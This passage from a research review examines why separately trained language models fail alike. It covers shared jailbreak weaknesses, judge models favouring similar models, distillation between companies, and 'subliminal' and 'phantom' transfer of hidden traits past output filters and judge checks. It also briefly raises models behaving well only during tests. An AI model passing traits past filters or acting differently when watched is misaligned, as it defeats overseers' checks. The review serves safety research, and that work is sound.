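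The comparison groups also differ. Chang and colleagues held the architecture, tokenizer, model size and post-training fixed and swapped one web-based recipe for another. That isolates the effect of the recipe, but most of the recipes are closely related. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on The Pile with pairs that could differ in everything, including developer, size and post-training. Their gap of 0.18 is therefore closer to the difference between sharing a corpus and having little documented in common than to the effect of data alone.

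The score of 0.17 also doesn't represent models with unrelated data. Many of the models with no known relationship come from developers that don't publish their corpora, and those corpora may well overlap. Even if the models had no training page in common, they would have learned about the same world and would put "Paris" high on the list after "The capital of France is".

Neither study compares runs on nearly identical web corpora with runs on something as different as Common Corpus, all with the same design and post-training. That comparison would settle the question. The failures did change with the recipe that kept only 3% of DCLM, which hints that models fail differently when their data differs enough.

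### Frontier models

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a leading model. If computation is proportional to weights times training tokens, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took about 1,900 times as much computation as pretraining one of Magnusson and colleagues' billion-weight models. The models trained on The Pile are larger, with up to 20 billion weights, but they belong to a generation that ended around 2023 and predate the heavily filtered corpora and long reinforcement learning of current systems.

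Separate runs may become more alike as models grow, but the evidence is weak. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions converged faster late in training. In the jailbreak experiments, the gap between copies of one run and separate runs was 0.204 with 150 million weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with a billion. These figures show no steady trend, and the smaller models failed on so many prompts that the comparison is difficult. Results from models this small are a poor basis for predicting what happens at a thousand times the scale.

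The kinds of failure tested are also limited. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, using thousands of examples. A tendency to behave well only during tests would have to arise some other way, perhaps during reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out of their post-training. Their results don't show whether two separate runs would both develop this tendency. Next-token lists are even weaker evidence on this question, since two models can have similar lists and pursue different goals.

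The jailbreak study could be repeated with larger models. Chang and colleagues mention ten existing runs of a model with 7 billion weights. The runs differ only in their starting weights, and each took about 15,000 processor-hours. Giving those models identical safety training would show whether separate runs still differ as much at seven times the size. Testing the effect of data at that size would need more pretraining runs, on corpora as different as possible.

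## How alike the errors of released models are

Released models are much larger than the ones in the controlled experiments. Public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions, so researchers can easily measure how often they make the same mistakes. The causes are much harder to identify because the models differ in many ways at once.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured agreement when both models are wrong on two leaderboards, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM.

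| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten choices | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 with four choices | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They then subtracted the human rating from each model's rating. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

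A linear regression then estimated how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement (or, for the résumés, to its correlation).

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pair with nothing listed below in common | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not tested | not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

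The company effect for résumés is too small to distinguish from zero. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy that share both a company and an architecture have a predicted agreement of 0.54. Two models that share neither have the same predicted agreement if each is two standard deviations more accurate than average. Buying from a second company therefore does little to avoid shared mistakes if both companies sell very accurate models.

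The 0.076 estimate for architecture probably overstates the effect of the design. Hugging Face's leaderboard accepts fine-tuned models from anyone, and Kim and colleagues kept up to five from each contributor. Two models fine-tuned from the same Llama model share an architecture, but they also started from the same weights. The regression can't separate the effect of shared architecture from that of shared starting weights, and the 42.3% average also includes such pairs.

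### Agreement rises with ability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that uses the probabilities a model gives to every option:

κ_p = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if each model gave the right answer its average probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. For two models that give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-choice questions, this is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If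 their observed agreement is 0.64, κ_p is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average κ_p was higher in the more accurate groups, in all 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro test and most tasks in another test. When they sorted the questions by how many models got them right, similarity was about the same at every level and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so hard questions don't seem to explain the trend.

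Guessing may partly explain why stronger models make more similar errors. A weak model often guesses almost at random, so its wrong answers are scattered across the options. A stronger model can rule out the implausible options, so its remaining errors fall on the few plausible ones, as do those of other strong models. This would happen even if the models had no training text in common.

The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, and Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction data. They also compared the Mamba and transformer versions of Falcon3 7B with Llama and Mistral models of similar accuracy.

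| Pair | κ_p, base models | κ_p, instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.017, 0.011 | 0.067, 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.042, 0.024 | 0.173, 0.158 |

They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among the base models, the two Falcons are the most alike, which fits that conclusion. But among the instruction-tuned models, the Falcon transformer is closer to other companies' transformers than to the Falcon Mamba model, which doesn't fit the conclusion well. Neither result is strong, because there is only one Mamba model.

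### Judges, teachers and employers

Shared errors distort the scores when one model grades another. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 four-choice questions correctly, a second model answers 60 correctly, and both miss 15 of the same questions. Both are then right on 55. If the judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, and the two models give the same wrong answer on nine of the 15, the second model scores 55 + 9 = 64 instead of 60. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, they would agree on five of the 15 on average, and the second model's average score would be the correct 60.

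Kim and colleagues found this inflation for every judge they tried on HELM when the graded model was less accurate than the judge. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low because the judge marked some of their correct answers wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that read free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge (κ_p). Much of this came from accuracy, because more accurate models should get higher scores and are also more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Picking a judge from another company therefore reduces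 favouritism only if its errors also differ from those of the model being judged.

Differences between models are also useful in training. Developers sometimes train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, and the strong model can outperform its teacher. In Goel and colleagues' 180 training runs, the student gained more on tasks where it and the teacher had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

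Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their higher accuracy mattered more.

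### Forecasts of the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742, averaging 0.771. The effective number of models is therefore 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771) = 1.18. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result.

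The 1.18 correctly describes how little the variance of the error falls when the three forecasts are averaged. But it is poor evidence that the models are alike, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Two forecasters who each toss a coin to choose between 20% and 80% make unrelated forecasts, each with a variance of 0.09. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, which both forecasters' errors share. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74, as high as for two of the model pairs.

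Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research that used different questions. A better test would compare each model's forecast with the human crowd's forecast for the same event. This would remove most of the luck, since the crowd was much more accurate than any of the three models.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors varied by topic much as the models' did, and infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. That is possible, but the comparison covers only five topics.

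### Questions that every model misses

A user who can choose among many models needs only one of them to be right, as long as the user can tell which. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore examines β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No method that picks one model's answer can be right more than 1 − β of the time. The correlations between pairs of models don't determine β or how often a majority is wrong.

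The study tested 67 models from 21 providers. In its original results, all 67 missed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. The difference looked like a large shared blind spot.

The project's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), reports that an audit in September traced 16 of the 17 cases to faulty grading and one to an answer that had been cut off. For example, one reference answer was "864 inches²", and the grading program did not accept any model's way of writing it. The corrected count is 0 of 330, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The audit also found no question that every model got wrong in tests of graduate-level science and competition programming. The one remaining case was an MMLU-Pro question that reviewers considered ambiguous.

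The corrected result is reassuring about very large pools of models, but less so about small ones. A question is left out of β if even one of the 67 models answers it correctly, and someone who runs only three models may not be running that one.

### What flawed questions do to the numbers

Grading errors are common enough elsewhere that they can make models' mistakes look more alike than they are. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* cites an error rate of up to 5% for the maths problems in GSM8K and describes three kinds of flaw: ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have answer keys that no answer can match, and two models each miss 5% of the remaining questions, independently of each other. Both models would be marked wrong on the same 5.2% of all questions, and their measured error correlation would be 0.49, although their real errors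 are unrelated.

Wrong answer keys in a multiple-choice test also make the errors of accurate models look more alike than those of weak ones. When a question's key is wrong, accurate models will mostly choose the true answer, so most of them are marked wrong for the same choice. The table assumes that 3% of questions have a wrong key and that the models' real errors are random and unrelated.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Choices | Agreement when both are marked wrong | With correct keys |
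| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4 | 36% | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 4 | 89% | 33% |
| 50% | 10 | 13% | 11% |

Wrong answer keys could therefore produce some of the 60% agreement on HELM and some of its rise with accuracy. The effect is smaller if the models' real errors also overlap, because flawed questions then make up less of what both models miss. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where even Llama-3.1-70B got only about half the questions right, a few wrong keys can't explain an agreement of 42%.

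### Tempting answers and favourite letters

A tempting wrong option can also make unrelated models agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes many of these errors to attractive wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but majority voting gives no way to identify which one.

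If tempting wrong options were the only cause of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured, one wrong option would have to attract about 75% of all errors on a typical four-choice question, and about 64% on a ten-choice question. Those shares are high but not absurd, since exam writers try to include tempting options.

A wrong option may be tempting because many web pages repeat it, so temptation and shared text aren't always competing explanations. Another may be tempting because it results from a common arithmetic mistake, which a model could make whatever text it was trained on. Giving the same questions to people would help distinguish these cases. If people who miss a question also choose the same wrong option, the question itself is enough to explain the shared error, although people read some of the same misleading text.

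In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek the same 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, and their error patterns across ten features of writing systems correlated at 0.85 to 0.98. Fukui attributes these similarities to the text that all four learned from, which shows how easily researchers can infer a shared corpus from shared errors.

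But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that all get it wrong must give the same answer. About 44% of the shared errors concern whether a script has a religious use, which depends partly on how the reference database defines religious use. The pattern persists without that feature, but the study does not compare these models with models trained on other text.

Models can also agree because they prefer the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 four-choice questions, moving the options so that each correct answer appeared once at each letter. Ali looked for groups of questions that the same models got right or wrong together, which could indicate a shared gap in knowledge. The largest pattern was overall skill. The next largest followed the letter of the correct answer and hardly depended on the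 question's content.

That second pattern came largely from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order and so appeared to know the questions whose correct answer was "A". Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference would pass this test at most once in 256 times. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it seemed to depend on Llama-3.2-1B and on two pairs of closely related models, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

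Kim and colleagues used leaderboard answers without rotating the options, so their figures include any preference the models share for particular answer letters. Such a preference is unlikely to explain why accurate models agree more, since a model that knows most of the answers rarely has to guess. Ali's study doesn't rule out other shared errors, because it tested whether the same models miss the same groups of questions, not whether two models choose the same wrong answer.

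### Undeclared relatives

Questions that are hard, flawed or have tempting wrong answers should affect all equally accurate pairs of models about equally, so they can't easily explain why some pairs agree much more than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models by how well their outputs compress together, a measure of shared patterns in the text. This measure predicted which models failed together on ten benchmarks, even after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, so something about the models themselves must matter too.

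Some supposedly separate models may be derivatives of others. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four of roughly 3,100. Two Meta models documented as related agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. One could be a version of the other, or the leaderboard could have recorded the same answers twice.

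Hidden relationships like this can't explain the average, though. If unrelated models agreed on a third of their shared errors and hidden copies agreed on all of them, 40% of HELM's pairs would have to be copies for the average to reach 60%, which would mean about 45 of the 71 models were copies of one another.

### Convergence on one world

Capable models might make similar errors because they have all learned about the same world. Suppose a model is asked whether an obscure flightless bird can fly, and its training data included little about that bird. Most birds can fly, so "yes" is a sensible guess, though wrong. Two models could learn that most birds can fly from training sets with no documents in common, and then make the same mistake.

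Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input, such as a sentence or a photograph. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that networks converge on a common representation of the underlying world as they grow and learn from more data, whether that data is text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects we see are imperfect shadows of ideal forms.

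The main evidence came from captioned pictures. For each picture, an image model finds the ten other pictures with the closest representations. A language model does the same with the captions. The picture's score is the fraction of items the two lists share, so two shared items out of ten give a score of 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher average scores, although no one had trained them to match the image model.

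A close match would be strong evidence against the shared-text explanation, because an image model isn't trained on text from web pages. But convergence would not fully explain shared errors. Models that converge on an accurate picture of the world should make fewer errors, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which errors they will still share.

### Translating between text models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, proposed a stronger version for models of the same kind. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for use in search. Two such models usually give completely different numbers for the same sentence. Jha and colleagues tried to learn how to translate one model's numbers into another's without using any sentence that both models had processed.

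The program vec2vec learns from a million passages for each model, with no passages in common. It adjusts the translation until a second network can't distinguish translated lists from real ones. Translating a list there and back must also return the original, and texts that were close together must stay close.

The test of vec2vec's translations was whether each translated text was closer to its true counterpart than to any of 8,191 others. This was true in 99% of cases between GTR and Granite, which come from different base networks. On hospital records, a kind of text that vec2vec had not learned from, the figure fell to between 51% and 60%.

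Some of the other pairs are weaker evidence than they look. GTE, Stella and E5 all build on the BERT network. The right text was the closest every time between GTE and Stella, even without any translation, which suggests these two share an ancestor. The GTR and Granite result is more convincing. It shows that two text models can organize English sentences in very similar ways, but both models learned from human writing, so it can't show whether the similarity comes from the world or from the text.

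### How much of the convergence survives

Koepke and colleagues repeated the picture test with many more candidates. The score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 captioned pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there are few cars to choose from. In a large one, the image model finds a car seen from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The score stayed stable if the lists grew with the collection, which means the two models still agreed on broad categories. Two image models, or two language models, also kept agreeing with each other in the larger collections.

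*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found a problem with how researchers measure the trend. They usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best score, so larger models, which have more layers, are more likely to score high by chance. Shuffling which caption belongs to which picture shows how high the chance score is. After correcting for this, the study found little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations, but models still increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours.

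The newest criticism, from September 2026, partly restores the original claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues) points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour test looks at small groups and ignores exact distances, while the other measures look at the whole collection and depend on distances. The paper therefore adds a test that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. For each model, the test connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with ability after the correction for luck.

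Agreement weakened when they required the distances to match as well. They multiplied the credit for each shared link by

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 1, a 5% difference in length reduces the credit by about 5%. At τ = 0.01, the same difference removes more than 99% of it. It isn't surprising that few links pass so strict a test, and a model can answer most questions without getting such distances exactly right. For shared errors, the agreement about which things are related is probably the more relevant result.

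### Telling one world from shared text

In the picture test, models that learn from the same kind of material agree in fine detail, while image and language models agree mainly on broad categories. This difference suggests that the similarity does not come from the world alone, since the gap should then be smaller. But a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture, so the two kinds of model may differ because each lacks information the other has.

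A fairer test, missing from the controlled experiments, would compare language models trained on a web corpus with others trained on something like Common Corpus. Researchers would have to remove any documents the two corpora share and make the two groups of models similarly accurate. If models converge because they model the same world, two models from different groups should choose the same wrong answers almost as often as two from the same group, and any gap should shrink as the models improve. If shared text is the main cause, the gap should be large and persist.

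Even a large overlap between the groups would leave some doubt, because separate authors can repeat the same popular myth. Researchers could remove this doubt by adding invented claims to one corpus, such as a false founding date for a small town. There is no reason to prefer one false date over another, so models that give that date must have got it from the text. The same reasoning applies to the names models give story characters, since there is no right answer that would lead them to agree.

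The two explanations also differ on which errors will last. Errors that come from sensible guesses, like the one about the flightless bird, should become rarer as models learn more exceptions. An error that nearly every source repeats could survive in much better models, because more training on those sources would reinforce it.

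## Similarity that comes from post-training and machine-written text

Separately trained models also agree on choices that have no correct answer, such as what to name a character in a story, and facts about the world can't cause this agreement. It could come from the web crawl, but it could also come from post-training or from training on text that another model wrote.

### Lighthouses and their keepers

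In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by sending each model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each, with no other instructions. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and "lighthouse". Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse.

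Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because those words were the most common in these same stories, so the selection accounts for some of the 88.3%. But human writers rarely use them. Of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum, at most 1.4% contain any of the 11, based on the sum of the counts for each word.

The paper describes little difference between the models, but its own counts per million words show large differences in the names.

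| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 (7 billion weights) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, while GPT more often uses Mara and Olmo more often uses Elara. Claude seldom uses any of the three names, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The models' stories share a setting and a mood more than character names, just as two models can get the same question wrong but choose different answers.

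### Searching the training data

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of the words in 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021, the web text in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, and Olmo 3's post-training data. They trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text in the two Olmo 3 datasets. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction |
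| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in novels, and 600 times as common as in web fiction. The post-training stories are closer to the generated stories in how often they use such names, especially "Elara", which is 90 times as common in them as in web fiction. Only three of the Reddit stories contain "Elara", so other language models probably wrote most of the post-training stories that contain it.

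Even so, only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (3.9%) contain any of the 11 words. If Olmo 3 simply imitated those stories, about 4% of its own would contain one. Copying the most common patterns in its training text, whether from the crawl or from post-training, therefore can't explain its use of these words.

The later stages of post-training are a more likely place for the habit to grow. The words appear in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Both of the later stages can greatly amplify a small tendency. If training maximizes a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

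new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1% of a model's stories take place in a lighthouse, those stories score 0.5 higher than the rest, and β is 0.1. Their odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and they become 60% of the output.

Nobody has shown that lighthouse stories score higher. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that a lighthouse keeper is a safe alternative, but they left this for future work. They also counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so their figures don't show whether preferred answers contain these words more often than rejected ones. Asking Olmo 3's base model for stories would show whether the pattern starts before post-training. The other three developers don't publish their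 data, so it is a guess that all four used the same preference data.

Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* suggests WildChat, a public collection of conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, as a possible cause. Stories derived from WildChat make up about three quarters of the post-training stories and more than half of those with one of the 11 words. But only about 3% of the WildChat stories contain such a word, a lower rate than in most of the other sources. Retraining Olmo 3 without the WildChat stories would test the explanation. Gizmodo also reports that Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in two thirds of the stories, but that is the share containing "Elias", "keeper" or "lighthouse" in some combination. Elias appears in 26.5%.

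### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured similarity over a wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended questions people had asked chatbots, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

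Answers to the same question from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. One of the highest scores, 0.81, was for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, the two chatbots that Mansour and Heckel had trouble telling apart. Jiang and colleagues also selected the 50 most similar answers to each question. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model answered in its own distinct way.

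These numbers are less dramatic than they sound. Two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format, so they will score far above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models. When two answers to the same question gave different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as for the least similar pairs of models in the original study. The paper also calculated that the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

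Some of the effect remained, since Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs of answers from a single model scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. The 61% is evidence that individual models repeat themselves, not that different models resemble each other.

The study's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of the original answers and in 81% of answers from 15 newer models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned the metaphor from human writing. The lighthouse keeper is better evidence of a cause other than the crawl, because human writers don't share the habit. Neither study compared the models' metaphors with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of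 the participants' answers.

Jiang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They mention shared data pipelines and contamination with machine-written text as possibilities.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is the most direct way to transfer one model's behavior to another. Thinking Machines did this openly when it fine-tuned Inkling on text generated by Kimi K2.5.

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale without permission. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. According to CyberScoop, the agencies said that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*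 (Chan, 2026) reports that the advisory names Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as sources and dates the activity to late 2024 or earlier.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry also called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July, the commerce ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

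The two governments disagree about who distills whom and whether it is wrong, but neither treats the practice as rare. Evidence beyond their statements comes from a Reuters review, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), of more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other documents. These describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American models' output.

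The amount of text involved in distillation is large for post-training but small for pretraining. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 16 billion tokens, which is only 0.1% of Kimi K2's pretraining corpus but more than a third of the 45 billion tokens in Olmo 3's post-training. Distillation on this scale is therefore more likely to affect how a model answers, reasons and refuses than what it knows about obscure subjects. Refusals may be particularly sensitive. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, replacing 13% of the fine-tuning examples greatly changed which jailbreaks worked, while reordering the post-training examples had little effect. If several companies take their examples from the same teacher model, their models could share its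 weaknesses even if their pretraining corpora have little in common.

### Machine-written pages in the corpus

Pretraining data also includes text from other models. Some developers add it deliberately, as Nvidia did with the 2.1 trillion tokens of web pages rephrased by a Qwen model. A rephrased page keeps most of the original's facts, but its wording and omissions come from Qwen. If Qwen replaced an unusual but true claim with a more familiar false one, every model trained on that corpus would learn from the altered page.

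Other machine-written text enters training data by accident, because people post it online and crawlers collect it. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites an estimate that AI writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Stories about Elias are spreading in the same way. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that they are flooding self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites, although hardly anyone searched for the name before late 2025. Future corpora may contain enough of these stories for base models to learn to write about him from the crawl, even if the habit began in post-training.

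Vu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this cycle. Each developer starts with public data that all of them use and private data of its own. At every update, it trains on a mixture of its original data and new text from everyone's latest models, where α is the share of new text. In the simplest case, each model has one number to learn, all the datasets are equally informative and there is no sampling noise. The new estimate is then

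(1 − α) × original estimate + α × average of all the latest estimates

Suppose two models start with estimates of 4 and 8, and α is 0.5. Their next estimates are 5 and 7, and they stay there because the average remains 6. If the true value is 6, both models have improved. If it is 9, the first has improved, the second has got worse, and their errors are closer together.

In the experiments with language models, the models gained from each other's private data, but their performance on shared tasks became more alike. A model with no data on a subject can learn about it from text that other models wrote. But if only one developer had good data on that subject, its model's mistakes could spread to all the others.

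### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Filtering another model's answers before training on them doesn't always remove that model's traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, then discarded any output that contained anything else. When they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, it often came to prefer owls too.

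The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87% of the time when training used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which allows only a very restricted kind of change. With 500,000 sequences, Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer when they trained all the weights, contrary to the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on such adapters.

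Abilities can pass this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model trained to count letters and a student model trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

A student model can pick up a teacher's trait by training on numbers the teacher wrote. Separate pretraining gives some protection against dangerous traits spreading this way, because the transfer works mainly when teacher and student have the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why the base model matters. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction. The shift makes the teacher favour cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes. A student with the same base model can match those digits by learning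 the same shift, which makes it favour cats too. In a network with different weights, the direction for cats is different and has different side effects, so the digits carry no useful information about cats.

Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and Olmo models. Applying a model's own shift for a trait helped it predict numbers it had written under that trait's influence, but applying Olmo's shift to Olmo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Separate pretraining blocks this kind of signal because it gives each network a different internal arrangement, even when the corpora are similar.

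### What crosses between base models

Feng and colleagues found that number-based preferences do transfer between different base models, though weakly, and they discuss two related effects that transfer more easily.

In phantom transfer, the teacher has a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers. A filter removes every answer that mentions the country, and a language model judge checks for subtler signs. Students still learn the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the meaning of the remaining answers, which a student can learn from without sharing the teacher's weights. People and language models could often identify these traces.

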